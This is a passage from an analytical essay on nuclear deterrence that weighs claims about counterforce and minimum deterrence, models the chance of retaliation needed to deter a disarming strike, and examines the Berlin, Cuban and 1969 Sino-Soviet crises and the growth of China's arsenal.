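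A force that meets the standard today may also fail it later. Lieber and Press, who first published this part of their argument in 2017 as "The New Era of Counterforce", hold that more accurate weapons, better sensors and faster data processing, including artificial intelligence, are wearing away the stalemate of the late Cold War. In the twenty-missile example, a second independent shot at each launcher would raise A's chance of destroying all twenty from 36 to 95 per cent. Extra warheads can therefore make up for a good deal of inaccuracy, but they are no use against a launcher that A has not found, which is why sensors matter so much.

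An attacker also need not destroy everything in the first minutes. Brendan Rittenhouse Green, whom Avey also reviews, argues that disrupting the enemy's command system can buy time to find and destroy the remaining weapons, and missile defences might then stop a small, disorganised reply. These writers say that a government might come to think such a strike worth trying if the stakes were high enough, though none of them says it would be easy.

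Craig and Amadae accept the technical claims but object to the use of American plans as evidence. They write that military staffs planned throughout the Cold War to win a nuclear war, but political leaders decided what to do when war was close. In Craig and Amadae's reading, American leaders made major concessions over Berlin and Cuba to avoid war, despite massive nuclear superiority. A policy's long life also doesn't prove that it had a good strategic reason. The United States refused to recognise communist China for thirty years and fought in Vietnam for a decade, and most people now regard both as mistakes.

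This is a strong objection to inferring a state's beliefs from its war plans. It is weaker against the claim about wartime, because the leaders in those crises were deciding whether to enter a war, while Lieber and Press write about leaders already in one. Their prediction has little direct evidence, because no two nuclear-armed states have fought a major war. It also favours the other side, because if a conventional war against a small nuclear power could so easily turn nuclear, a cautious government has a strong reason not to begin one. Avey similarly argues that the accounts of nuclear competition in all four books add to the reasons to fear that a war would get out of control.

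### The 2013 study of minimum deterrence

*Minimum Deterrence* (Payne 2013), a study from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, applies the criticism to proposals for cutting the American arsenal to anywhere between a few weapons and several hundred. Keith Payne directed the study and was the institute's president. Wirtz and colleagues place him in the school that wants to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. James Schlesinger, who chaired the senior review group, had been a chief architect of that approach as secretary of defense. The study concludes that the core propositions of minimum deterrence are "demonstrably false, implausible or self-contradictory". It is a work of advocacy, but several of its arguments are good.

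The most important objection concerns prediction. Anyone who promises that a small force will reliably deter must assume that all rational leaders see their situation in much the same way. Payne replies that leaders have varied too much for anyone to make such a promise. They also value different things. A ruler may care more about his own survival and his instruments of power than about a city, and he may have hidden both where a small force could not threaten them. If so, even the certain loss of a city might not stop him, contrary to the claim that one detonation is damage enough.

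Payne also warns against relying on a few submarines. The fewer a country has at sea, the more an enemy gains by learning to track them, and a single technical breakthrough could expose the whole force. American governments of both parties have kept land-based missiles and bombers as well as submarines, largely as insurance against such a surprise. The argument is weaker against the 311-weapon plan of Forsyth and colleagues, which would keep all three.

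Another objection is that nuclear forces serve purposes besides deterrence. Payne wants American forces to reassure allies and to limit the damage if deterrence fails, and both aims may require more weapons than deterrence does. He adds that if a few surviving weapons are enough to deter any state, then North Korea can deter the United States, and other hostile states will want the same ability. Washington would not welcome that result, but it isn't evidence that the theory is wrong.

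The argument from unpredictability also weakens the case for Payne's own recommendations. If nobody can know that 300 warheads will deter, the same is true of 1,550, which was the limit on deployed warheads under the New START treaty and the lowest figure that General Kevin Chilton, then in charge of American strategic forces, told the Senate in 2010 he could endorse. Payne can fairly say that a larger and more varied force gives a president more ways to threaten what a particular enemy values. He is less convincing when he treats uncertainty only as a danger, because he also writes, much as Bundy had, that nuclear threats can make the results of aggression seem "uncontrollable and incalculable" to a would-be attacker, and that this appears to have kept the peace on occasion.

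### The retaliator's problem

A victim that still has a working weapon may be afraid to use it, and an attacker can plan its strike to make that more likely. Suppose A destroys nineteen of B's twenty missiles, spares B's cities and has thousands of warheads left. It then offers to leave the cities alone if B surrenders. If B's leader fires the last missile, A loses one city and B probably loses all of its own. The missile is useful to B mainly as a threat, and B loses that threat by firing it. A government planning the attack can foresee this and decide that one surviving missile is less dangerous than it looks.

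The balance of forces matters here even though A cannot be sure of escaping a hit. B hesitates to retaliate because A has kept warheads in reserve. If A had to use every warhead in its first strike, B could retaliate without risking a second strike. Superiority may therefore lower the chance of retaliation by frightening B as well as by destroying its weapons.

Wohlstetter raised a version of this problem for the superpowers. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, replying to the historian Theodore Draper, he criticised the view that the West must threaten to annihilate Soviet society even though carrying out the threat would also destroy Western society. He asked what would happen if that threat failed to stop an attack "confined enough to leave us an obvious continuing stake in survival". People who wanted nuclear weapons only for deterrence seemed to be saying that the victim should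 then do nothing. A government with hundreds of surviving weapons can at least fire a few and hold back the rest, which a government with one missile cannot do.

Bundy's appeal to uncertainty applies here too, since A cannot count on B's leader to reason calmly after nineteen nuclear explosions, or even to know that his cities are intact. B can also arrange in advance to fire the last missile without a new decision, though this brings back the risk of accident that Wohlstetter put first among his hurdles. These replies make retaliation possible, and perhaps likely, but not certain.

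The retaliator's problem is also hard to reconcile with Lieber and Press's argument. They expect A to strike because a losing B might use nuclear weapons against a much stronger enemy, while the retaliator's problem assumes that B would be unwilling to do so. If B's leader is desperate enough that A sees a need to disarm B, that leader may well be desperate enough to retaliate. The two arguments are consistent only if the strike itself changes B's position. Before the strike, B can fire one missile as a warning and keep nineteen to protect its cities, but afterwards it has only one missile, and firing it would leave nothing in reserve.

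## How large the chance of retaliation must be

Waltz and his critics disagree partly about how likely retaliation must be to deter an attack, and neither side worked out a figure. Waltz thought that a low probability would be enough, while Lieber and Press think that a government already at war might accept that risk. Both can be right, because the risk a government will accept depends on what it expects to happen if it does not attack.

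### The threshold chance

Suppose again that State A is considering a disarming strike on State B. Five quantities matter:

- r is the chance that B retaliates and at least one weapon reaches its target.
- V is what A gains from a strike that goes unanswered.
- D is the damage that retaliation does to A.
- I is what the strike costs A in any event, such as the weapons it uses up and the hostility of other states.
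- W is the cost of waiting, the loss A expects if it does not attack.

If A strikes, it gains V with probability 1 − r, loses D with probability r, and pays I either way. On average it can expect (1 − r)V − rD − I. If it waits, it can expect −W. Waiting is better for A when

(1 − r)V − rD − I < −W,

which rearranges to

r > (V + W − I) / (V + D).

The fraction on the right is the threshold chance. To see how it varies, we can measure everything in multiples of the prize, so that V = 1, and assume the attacker loses nothing from the strike itself, so that I = 0.

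| Damage from retaliation (D) | Cost of waiting (W) | Threshold chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | about 1% |
| 1,000 | 0 | about 0.1% |
| 100 | 20 | about 21% |
| 1,000 | 20 | about 2% |
| 100 | 100 | 100% |

When A has nothing to fear from waiting, a tiny chance of retaliation is enough to deter it, as Waltz supposed. A moderate fear of waiting raises the threshold about twentyfold. If W − I exceeds D, the threshold passes 100 per cent and even certain retaliation won't prevent the attack. "Any chance" of retaliation deters only if D is unboundedly large compared with everything else in the formula, including what A fears from waiting.

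The formula also distinguishes two claims that Bundy's successors conflated, that one certain detonation deters and that a small chance of one does. A certain detonation deters if D is greater than W − I, but for a 1 per cent chance of one to deter, D has to be about a hundred times as large as V + W − I.

Versions of this calculation are common in the literature. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, defines a state's "resolve" as the largest risk of a nuclear strike it would accept to prevail, and derives the same fraction without I. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, instead calculates how large the prize must be to justify a first strike, which is (I + rD)/(1 − r). With D = 100 and I = 0, a 1 per cent chance of retaliation requires a prize of about 1, and a 20 per cent chance requires a prize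 of 25. Tan assumes that a state which waits survives, so his version leaves out any loss from waiting, the term that worried Wohlstetter.

The value of D depends on how bad a leader would consider the damage, so nobody can look it up. Powell quotes Steve Fetter's calculation that a 20-kiloton bomb on a sparsely populated city without civil defence would kill 40,000 people and injure another 40,000. Powell thinks American leaders would probably find that far worse than staying out of a regional war, but a ruler who cares mostly about his own survival might not. Saying that D is a thousand times V just means that a leader would refuse the prize if it carried more than about a 0.1 per cent chance of the damage. The formula therefore shows how much worse than the alternatives a leader would have to consider a nuclear detonation for a small chance of one to deter, but it can't prove that small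 chances do deter.

### What makes waiting costly

The most dangerous reason for not wanting to wait is the fear of being attacked first. Suppose A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that B is about to launch all twenty of its missiles, which would do 200 units of damage. After a disarming strike by A, B's few remaining missiles could do only 100. A's expected damage from waiting is 10 per cent of 200, or 20, which gives the threshold of 21 per cent in the table. If A thinks the chance of an attack is 50 per cent, its expected damage from waiting rises to 100, and it would do no worse by striking even if it were sure of retaliation.

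In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Daniel Ellsberg of the RAND Corporation studied this problem with a model in which each superpower chooses between "Strike" and "Wait". He warned that nuclear weapons on both sides did not automatically produce deterrence. Even a government that greatly preferred peace to striking first might strike if it feared an attack enough. He used "critical risk" to mean the probability of an enemy attack at which a government would be indifferent between striking and waiting.

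In the example, A's critical risk is 50 per cent if B is certain to retaliate. If B has only a one-in-five chance of retaliating, A's critical risk drops to just under 10 per cent. Ellsberg thought a low critical risk was dangerous because every warning system sometimes produces ambiguous signals, and a government with a low critical risk might reasonably treat one of them as grounds to attack. B therefore benefits a good deal from having a chance of retaliation well above the level needed to deter an attack in calm peacetime.

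In Ellsberg's model, the exposed missiles in Europe that worried Wohlstetter lower the Soviet critical risk, because they make waiting more frightening without adding much to the retaliation a Soviet attack would bring. Submarines, mobile missiles and missiles in hardened shelters would raise it, because they would survive to retaliate without adding much to an American first strike.

Each side's fear can also increase the other's. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether two rational players could reason their way into a war that neither wanted. A might fear an attack only because it thinks B fears one, and B might fear A for the same reason, so that a small initial probability of attack multiplies. Ellsberg thought this interaction mattered most when both sides' critical risks were low, as they are when two states have a few exposed missiles each.

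He also pointed out that waiting must look more than slightly better than striking, because the defender may have misjudged what the attacker wants, conditions may change, or a subordinate may act without orders. The worse a strike looks, the less likely any of these is to lead to one, and the more careful the other side's leaders will be about accidents and false alarms.

### From surviving missiles to a chance of retaliation

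The threshold must be compared with r, which depends on how reliably A can destroy B's missiles. If A has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of B's twenty missiles, and each shot succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one missile survives is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. If A's chance against each missile is 99 per cent, the figure is 18 per cent. When D is 100 and the cost of waiting is zero, the threshold is 1 per cent, and A would need about a 99.95 per cent chance of destroying each missile to bring the chance of a survivor below it. If the cost of waiting is 20, about 98.8 per cent would be enough, so A could tolerate a failure rate of about 1 in 86 instead of 1 in 2,000.

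A surviving missile still has to clear the rest of Wohlstetter's hurdles. Suppose that four in five surviving missiles work and half of those get past A's defences. Suppose also that the strike has an even chance of cutting B's leader off from every launcher, and that a leader who can still give the order has an even chance of deciding to do so. These figures are invented, but they show how quickly the chance of retaliation can shrink.

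| Chance that at least one missile… | A destroys 90% on average | A destroys 99% on average |
|---|---|---|
| survives | 88% | 18% |
| survives and works | 81% | 15% |
| also gets past the defences | 56% | 8% |
| also receives a launch order, if B's leader gives one | 28% | 4% |
| hits A, once B's will to retaliate is taken into account | 14% | 2% |

Both final figures are above 1 per cent, so either force would deter an attacker that had nothing to fear from waiting. But neither reaches 21 per cent, so the same twenty missiles could deter A in an ordinary year and fail to deter it in a crisis.

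Extra missiles cannot make up for a severed command link. If B had two hundred missiles instead of twenty, at least one would almost certainly survive, work and get past the defences, even if an attack destroyed 90 per cent of them. But if there is an even chance that no launch order gets out, the chance of retaliation cannot exceed 50 per cent. A cheap second way of sending the order might do more for B than another hundred missiles. Attacking the link is also risky for A. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, notes that attacks on command systems during a conventional war could inadvertently undermine a state's ability to retaliate, and that a state about to lose that ability might escalate dramatically to save it.

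Failures that affect many weapons at once can also help the defender. A's missiles may share a software fault, its planners may have misunderstood how B's shelters are built, or someone may leak the date of the attack. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the whole attack fails in this way, making each missile more accurate would not remove that chance. B would then retaliate with most of its force in those cases. This is the best reason to think the real chance of retaliation seldom falls as low as 0.1 per cent.

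The will to retaliate is partly under B's control. Ellsberg (1968) observed in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* that a threat is hard to believe when carrying it out would be costly or irrational. A government can make its threat more believable by binding itself irrevocably, by staking something it would lose if it backed down, by leaving the other side unsure what would be rational, or by seeming irrational. China has relied on the attacker's doubt instead. Wu accepts in *Certainty of Uncertainty* that this doubt must be high enough to deter, and in *Living with Uncertainty* (2020) judges Chinese retaliation "far from assured".

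### Risks that neither side fully controls

Thomas Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" relies on the risk that events will get out of hand, so no one has to choose retaliation. A step such as sending troops into a disputed area raises that risk for both sides, and each has to decide how much of it to bear.

Powell models a nuclear crisis as an auction in which each side bids the risk of nuclear war it will accept. That risk rises for as long as the crisis lasts. If state A would let it rise to 5 per cent and state B only to 2 per cent, B gives way at 2 per cent and A prevails, both having run the same risk. When both governments know which of them would go further, the less determined one has no reason to enter the contest. Crises happen when each side thinks it may be the more determined. Powell concludes that a small nuclear state can usually deter the United States from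 overthrowing its regime, because the regime would run greater risks to survive than the United States would to remove it.

In one of Powell's examples, each side thinks it equally likely that the other's resolve is above or below 10 per cent. A state whose own resolve is 10 per cent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent. It stops well short of its limit because going further would make victory more likely without guaranteeing it. The numbers are only illustrative, and the result does not apply to a disarming strike. The attacker makes a single decision and cannot pull out when the danger grows, so it has no similar reason to stop below its threshold.

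Missile defence raises the threshold by reducing the expected damage. If a defence stops 90 per cent of an attack, a D of 100 becomes 10, and with V = 1 and no loss from waiting the threshold rises from 1 to 9 per cent. Powell finds that missile defence would make the United States more willing to intervene against a small nuclear state, though only slightly unless the defence was very good. It would also tend to make a nuclear strike on the United States more likely, because Washington would push harder in a crisis with a less certain outcome. In his model, the risk of a strike falls below its original level only when the defence is almost flawless.

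These models largely assume the claim they seem to support, that the balance of forces does not matter. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, acknowledges that standard accounts leave the military balance out "largely by assumption". In his revised model, a state that uses more force puts more pressure on its opponent but also creates more risk. The challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more determined side. *Threading the Needle* (2025) builds on the same trade-off and argues that conventional threats against a nuclear power work best when the challenger can succeed militarily without reaching the level of escalation it wants to avoid.

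Schram links the risk of nuclear war to the balance of conventional forces. He assumes that evenly matched armies fight for longer, and that a longer war leaves more time for nuclear accidents. If p is the defender's chance of winning a conventional war, the chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is n / (n + α/(p(1 − p))), where n is the rate at which nuclear accidents happen and α sets how quickly wars end conventionally. With n = 0.1 and α = 1, the chance is about 2.4 per cent for an even contest and 0.9 per cent when one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning. More nuclear danger can make deterrence fail more often, because it also frightens the defender, and a challenger may expect a frightened defender to give way. Schram allows that a heavy opening attack may be riskier than a long war, which could reverse some of these results.

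Schelling's threat also depends on how easily a war can start without anyone deciding to start it. According to RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5*, the whole strategy assumes a strong possibility of inadvertent war. If leaders keep better control than Schelling supposed, the threat is weaker, at least once their opponents realise it. Deterrence depends on what opponents believe, and the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Powell quotes, concluded that leading officials in the Cuban missile crisis did think nuclear war could come without a cold-blooded decision.

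### Whether leaders reason this way

Leaders are unlikely to calculate a fraction before deciding whether to start a nuclear war. The formula is still useful if they respond to the same considerations, but several habits of mind could lead them to a different answer.

People's aversion to unknown odds favours existential deterrence. Many people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with fifty red and fifty black balls than from one with unknown proportions, though they have no reason to think red less likely in the second. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, concluded that in highly ambiguous situations many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates. Suppose a leader's best estimate of the chance of retaliation is 1 per cent, but his advisers cannot rule out 20 per cent. If he gives three-quarters of the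 weight to the estimate and a quarter to the worst case, he will act as if the chance were nearly 6 per cent.

But the chance of being attacked first is just as hard to estimate. A leader who puts it at 2 per cent but cannot rule out 30 per cent would, by the same rule, act as if it were 9 per cent. With the figures used earlier, this raises the chance of retaliation needed to deter an attack from about 5 to about 19 per cent. Dislike of unknown risks therefore deters attack best in quiet times, when waiting seems safe. In a crisis, it may make both attacking and waiting look worse.

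Leaders may also ignore small chances, as people do when they live on a flood plain without insurance. Waltz thought that leaders attend more to the possibility of a nuclear strike than to its probability. That would be true of a danger they pictured vividly, but a 1 per cent chance in a briefing paper may not affect them in the same way. Overconfidence is a greater problem, because small errors about each missile compound. If A's planners believe they can destroy each of B's twenty missiles with 99.95 per cent probability when the true figure is 90 per cent, they will report a 1 per cent chance that a missile survives when the true chance is 88 per cent. A would then attack even though B had a good chance of retaliating.

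If nuclear war is an infinite loss, every option has an infinite expected loss, because every option carries some risk of nuclear war. Attacking risks retaliation, and waiting always carries some chance that the enemy will attack first or that a false alarm will start a war. A leader who reasoned this way could not approve any option. Calling the loss infinite therefore doesn't remove the need for these numbers or show that the threshold is zero, so that any chance of retaliation deters.

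A more sensible approach is to let D grow and see how the threshold changes. Suppose that being attacked first has probability q and would be exactly as bad as suffering retaliation, so that W = qD. As D increases, V and I become negligible by comparison, and the threshold approaches q. The leader should then choose whichever course carries the smaller chance of nuclear disaster. In peacetime q may be a small fraction of 1 per cent, and almost any chance of retaliation will exceed it. But a leader who believes there is a 10 per cent chance of being attacked first, and a 5 per cent chance of retaliation if he strikes, has a reason to strike however terrible he thinks a nuclear war would be.

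## What leaders did when a rival's arsenal was small and might not survive

No historical case is an ideal test of these ideas. That would require a leader who badly wanted to destroy a rival's small arsenal, had some idea how likely retaliation was, and left a record of why he attacked or held back. The nearest cases are the crises over Berlin in 1961, Cuba in 1962 and the Sino-Soviet border in 1969, along with the decades in which China kept an arsenal that might not have survived a first strike. Nobody launched a disarming strike in any of these cases, so their value as evidence depends on why leaders held back.

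### Berlin, 1961

In the summer of 1961, as Burr (2001) recounts in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev demanded a German peace treaty by December that would make West Berlin a neutral "free city". If the Soviet Union cut off the city, the United States planned to send ground forces of increasing size to reopen the route. If those forces lost, the next step was nuclear war under SIOP-62, a plan with about 3,400 weapons available and targets in China and Eastern Europe as well as the Soviet Union. According to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that the full attack would kill some 108 million people in the Soviet Union alone, about half its population.

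Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist working for Bundy at the White House, doubted that a president would order the planned nuclear attack just because the Soviet army had thrown back three divisions in Germany. The attack was also so large that the Soviet Union would see it coming and retaliate. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, Kaysen's memorandum of 5 September (Kaysen, 1961), proposed a much smaller first strike aimed at the weapons that could reach the United States.

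Kaysen started with 88 aim points. Of these, 46 covered the home bases of Soviet bombers, 26 covered their staging bases, and 16 covered intercontinental missiles, which he thought were at no more than eight sites. Strikes on the staging bases could wait an hour. Of the remaining 62 aim points, 21 were close enough to another for one aircraft to hit both, so 41 bombers would be enough. Kaysen allowed for losing a quarter of the force on the way, so he planned to send 55. They would fly in at low altitude, where Soviet air defences were weak, and all reach their first targets within fifteen minutes of one another. He guessed that the raid would kill between 500,000 and a million people.

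Kaysen thought a strike had a "fair probability" of substantial success, but admitted that anywhere from none to nearly all of the Soviet force might survive and hit its targets. He never gave a numerical probability of retaliation. American intelligence might have missed some missile sites, and some Soviet bombers might be in the air or submarines on station. Even a few megatons on American cities could kill 5 to 13 million people.

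A completely successful raid was very unlikely. The planners of SIOP-62 often assigned several weapons to one target, and by Kaysen's account they still expected to hit the average aim point only 87 per cent of the time. If the smaller raid had done as well, and each attempt had succeeded or failed independently, the chance of hitting all 62 first-wave aim points would have been about 1 in 5,600, and the chance of hitting all 16 missile aim points about 11 per cent. Later waves could have hit some of the surviving targets, but the number would have depended on surprise. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Kennedy that month that Soviet crews could fire within five to ten minutes if they were on alert with their missiles fuelled, but might need three hours from routine standby.

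Kaysen's plan therefore allowed for some Soviet weapons surviving. The United States would keep a large force in reserve, tell Khrushchev that it would spare Soviet cities if he spared American ones, and offer him terms. The plan relied on the retaliator's problem, since Kaysen hoped that Soviet leaders with a few weapons left would be too afraid for their cities to use them. He conceded that nobody could know whether they would react this way.

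The study horrified some of Kennedy's staff. *Marcus Raskin Nuclear Provocation Watchdog*, in Foreign Policy In Focus, quotes the journalist Fred Kaplan, who wrote that Kennedy's speechwriter, Ted Sorensen, shouted at the man who told him about it and called him crazy. Marcus Raskin, who worked for the National Security Council, was even more appalled.

Kennedy asked whether a limited first strike was feasible. On 20 September he met General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, who doubted the latest intelligence estimate that the Soviet Union had only about 20 launch pads for intercontinental missiles. Power advised striking first if nuclear war became inevitable, once the United States had located the key targets. Kennedy did not comment on this advice but asked how quickly Soviet missiles could launch. In October Lemnitzer defended SIOP-62 and did not pursue the limited strike.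 Khrushchev waived his deadline on 17 October.

Others besides Kaysen thought about a first strike. The American Prospect's *U.S. Military Plan Nuclear First Strike 1963* (1994) reports that the armed forces had been preparing plans for a pre-emptive attack since 1957, and that military and intelligence leaders presented Kennedy with an assessment of the plans in July 1961. Some senior Air Force and CIA officials apparently believed that the American lead in missiles had created a temporary opportunity to attack.

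The Berlin crisis casts doubt on the claim that any chance of retaliation rules out an attack. Kaysen, a member of Bundy's own staff, thought that retaliation might kill millions of Americans but still wanted the president to have the option of striking first, because waiting was dangerous too. He was comparing a first strike not with peace but with the existing war plan, SIOP-62, which he thought would make retaliation inevitable. Military planners expected the Soviet Union to launch some weapons whatever the United States did, and still planned to win. Kaysen wrote that, by their reasoning, the United States would somehow have won if it lost 30 per cent of its people and the communist bloc lost 60 per cent. He was criticising this view and may have exaggerated it, but it is very different from Bundy's belief that one bomb on one city would be a catastrophic blunder.

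Defenders of existential deterrence can correctly reply that these were staff papers, and that Kennedy was more interested in preventing nuclear war than in planning one. But Khrushchev gave way before American troops were fighting for Berlin, so nobody knows what Kennedy would have done after a defeat in Germany. The crisis also doesn't show how leaders treat a small chance of retaliation, because the chance of at least some retaliation was much too high.

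### Cuba, 1962

In October 1962, American intelligence discovered that Khrushchev was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. American officials assumed the United States had a significant lead in intercontinental missiles and other long-range weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*. The Soviet Union had at most a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from its own territory.

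Kennedy's advisers considered bombing the missiles in Cuba. Waltz recalled that the Tactical Air Command estimated a strike would destroy 90 per cent of them, leaving about one in ten. Kennedy instead chose a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and Khrushchev withdrew the missiles.

People who think that small risks deter can point to that missing 10 per cent. *At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021) gives them some support. It examines the reasoning of key members of the Executive Committee, the group that advised Kennedy, and finds that whether the Soviet Union could feasibly retaliate with nuclear weapons was a crucial predictor of American policy. But feasible retaliation can also be likely, and even a perfect air strike on Cuba would have left Khrushchev with the missiles and bombers on Soviet soil. In *Deterrence and the Cold War*, Lebow and Stein (1995) write that Kennedy worried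 about a chain of events that would end in nuclear war. That is closer to the risk of escalation that Jervis described than to the risk that one missile would survive an air strike.

Kennedy also had good reasons to avoid an air strike that had little to do with its chance of success. The United States had far stronger conventional forces around Cuba, so he could begin with a blockade and still bomb or invade later. His advisers feared that Khrushchev would reply by blockading West Berlin. The son of Soviet deputy premier Anastas Mikoyan later said that the Soviet Union would have had to respond very strongly to an air strike.

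It is also disputed whether American superiority helped to end the Cuban missile crisis. Bundy, McNamara and Kennedy all agreed at the time that the missiles in Cuba did not realistically increase the military threat to the United States. In *Danger and Survival* (1988), Bundy argued that the danger of nuclear war, not the unfavourable ratio of forces, had restrained Khrushchev over both Berlin and Cuba. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Bundy believed that a leader facing this risk thinks much more about what a war might do to his own country, his power and his place in history than about what he could do to the enemy. Bundy therefore thought that superiority was no comfort to an American president, because even the smaller Soviet force could make any nuclear exchange a catastrophe for Americans.

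Marc Trachtenberg's *Influence of nuclear weapons in the Cuban missile crisis* (1985) reaches the opposite conclusion, that the strategic balance mattered in 1962 and that nuclear forces can have political influence. But it adds that this reveals little about what policy should be. Lebow and Stein cite the political scientist Richard Betts, among others, for the intermediate view that a nuclear advantage brings political influence only in confrontations over vital interests, such as the Cuban crisis. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that advocates of superiority have neglected or selectively read the original documents on Cuba and other crises.

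Part of the disagreement is about whether to look at Kennedy's thinking or Khrushchev's. The nuclear balance may have frightened Khrushchev without making Kennedy any bolder, and American records can show only what Americans thought. Khrushchev seems to have cared about the balance. Soviet officials told Lebow and Stein that America's strategic build-up, its missiles in Turkey and its claims of superiority had made them increasingly insecure. Lebow and Stein think this helped to convince Khrushchev that he had to protect the Soviet Union as well as Cuba. Unless he only wanted to defend Cuba, he took a huge risk to improve the balance, which Bundy thought made no difference.

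Despite American superiority, Kennedy secretly agreed to remove the missiles from Turkey and was willing to consider making that concession public. Bundy was right that having more weapons did not make nuclear war an acceptable risk for the stronger side. But the nuclear balance still mattered, because American efforts to stay ahead helped bring on the crisis.

### The Sino-Soviet border, 1969

When China and the Soviet Union fought on their border in 1969, the stronger side had much less reason to fear retaliation. China had tested its first bomb only five years earlier. By Wu's account, its nuclear forces consisted of two H-6 bombers and a small number of DF-2 missiles with a range of at most 1,250 kilometres, enough to reach several cities in the Soviet Far East. The missiles used fuel that crews could not store on board and depended on fixed equipment that was easy to attack. The Cultural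 Revolution had also thrown the missile force into chaos. In 1967 a political denunciation brought down its new commander forty-three days after his appointment, before he had even heard of it.

Soviet leaders apparently considered a nuclear attack on China. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, urged the Politburo to use nuclear weapons without restriction and end the Chinese threat for good. On 18 August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear facilities. Later that month American intelligence noticed that the Soviet air force in the Far East had stopped flying, which can mean an attack is coming. Articles in *Pravda* and a London newspaper hinted at nuclear war.

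Fearing a Soviet attack, most of China's leaders left Beijing. On 17 October Marshal Lin Biao put all Chinese forces on alert. Wu, writing in 2013, called this the only time China had put its nuclear weapons on alert. The Soviet Union did not attack.

Supporters of existential deterrence can say that the Soviet Union did not attack China's handful of clumsy weapons, even though it had every military advantage and a defence minister who wanted to use it. The UK government's *Issues in Sino-US Nuclear Relations* criticises an article that interprets the crisis in this way. Opponents can answer that the weapons failed to prevent Soviet threats and may have provoked them, since Moscow was proposing to bomb China's nuclear facilities. Lyle Goldstein (not Avery Goldstein) concluded from the crisis that a stronger state will be tempted to attack a new nuclear power before its arsenal grows. The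 advocates of superiority whom the Stimson Center criticises also cite the crisis as proof that a nuclear advantage gives a state leverage in a dispute.

The direct evidence suggests that Chinese nuclear weapons did not deter the attack. Vitaly Shlykov, who oversaw Soviet military intelligence estimates in the early 1970s, recalled that the Soviet Union did not fear China's nuclear potential in this period. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov told Shevchenko in 1970 that a large nuclear strike on China would mean world war, and that a limited one would lead to endless guerrilla fighting. Chinese leaders trusted in "people's war", Mao's strategy of using a vast population to wear down an invader over many years. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, flew to Beijing in September, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told him that China would resist a preventive war to the end, but did not mention nuclear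 retaliation.

If this explanation is right, the chance of nuclear retaliation was irrelevant, because a Soviet government that expected endless fighting in China had reason to hold back whether or not a DF-2 would survive. In the formula for the threshold chance, a long guerrilla war belongs under I, the harm the attacker suffers from striking whether or not the victim retaliates. If that harm is greater than the gain from striking and the harm from waiting combined, the threshold falls below zero, and the attacker should hold back even if nuclear retaliation is impossible.

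The case also counts against the claim that any chance of retaliation is enough to deter. An H-6 bomber could in theory have reached Moscow on a one-way flight. But Avery Goldstein's argument depends on the attacker having doubts, and neither Shlykov nor Ogarkov seems to have had any. Wu concludes that some uncertainty is too slight to deter, and calls Goldstein too optimistic.

The evidence for all this is thin. Shevchenko was reporting a private conversation years afterwards, and Shlykov was speaking from memory. The British document adds little, because it relies on the same memoir and an interview with a former Soviet intelligence officer. Zhou's silence about nuclear weapons may partly have reflected policy, since China had promised never to use them first and preferred to play them down.

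Moscow may not have intended to attack. Bundy thought the Soviet Union made its threats to get other governments to press China to stop the fighting. The question put to the Americans in August fits that explanation as well as it fits a plan for war. If the threats were a bluff, there was no attack for China's weapons or its people to deter.

### How China became able to deter

Wu's *Certainty of Uncertainty* tries to find the point at which China's arsenal became good enough to deter. He reasons that first-strike uncertainty was close to zero after the first test in 1964 and grew as the arsenal improved, so it must have crossed the threshold along the way. He looks for the moment when leaders changed their minds rather than calculating a percentage. He compares declassified American intelligence estimates with Chinese officials' memoirs and speeches, and finds that the two sides changed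 their minds about ten years apart.

| Period | China's main nuclear forces | Foreign view | Chinese view |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1970 | Two H-6 bombers in 1969, with more to follow, and a few DF-2 missiles | China could not retaliate | China could not rely on retaliating |
| Mid-1970s | About 25 DF-3 missiles added | China could retaliate | China could not rely on retaliating |
| Mid-1980s | About 110 DF-3, 8 DF-4 and 2 DF-5 missiles | China could retaliate | China could retaliate |

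In August 1971, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, said that the United States had some ability to disarm China but none to disarm the Soviet Union. By 1974, American intelligence estimated that China had a modest but credible ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union, mainly because it had deployed the DF-3, a mobile missile with a range of 2,650 kilometres. The DF-3 travelled with a train of service trucks, and its crew needed at least four hours to prepare it for launch. Still, Wu infers that foreign governments were satisfied once China had missiles that could move, hide and reach them.

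Chinese officials knew how badly the force worked. The missile troops first launched a missile without outside technicians in March 1977, and it was an old type about to be retired. Every year, after experienced soldiers went home, the force could not operate its missiles for about six months. In 1978, Deng Xiaoping still called China's bombs few and symbolic. Wu thinks Chinese leaders became confident only in 1984, when the force went on combat duty and could fire its own missiles.

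Foreign analysts could count China's missiles but could hardly tell whether they worked, so they assumed they did. That helped China for a decade, as Waltz would have predicted. But such protection is fragile. One good source inside the missile force could have told Moscow that the crews could not fire for half of each year.

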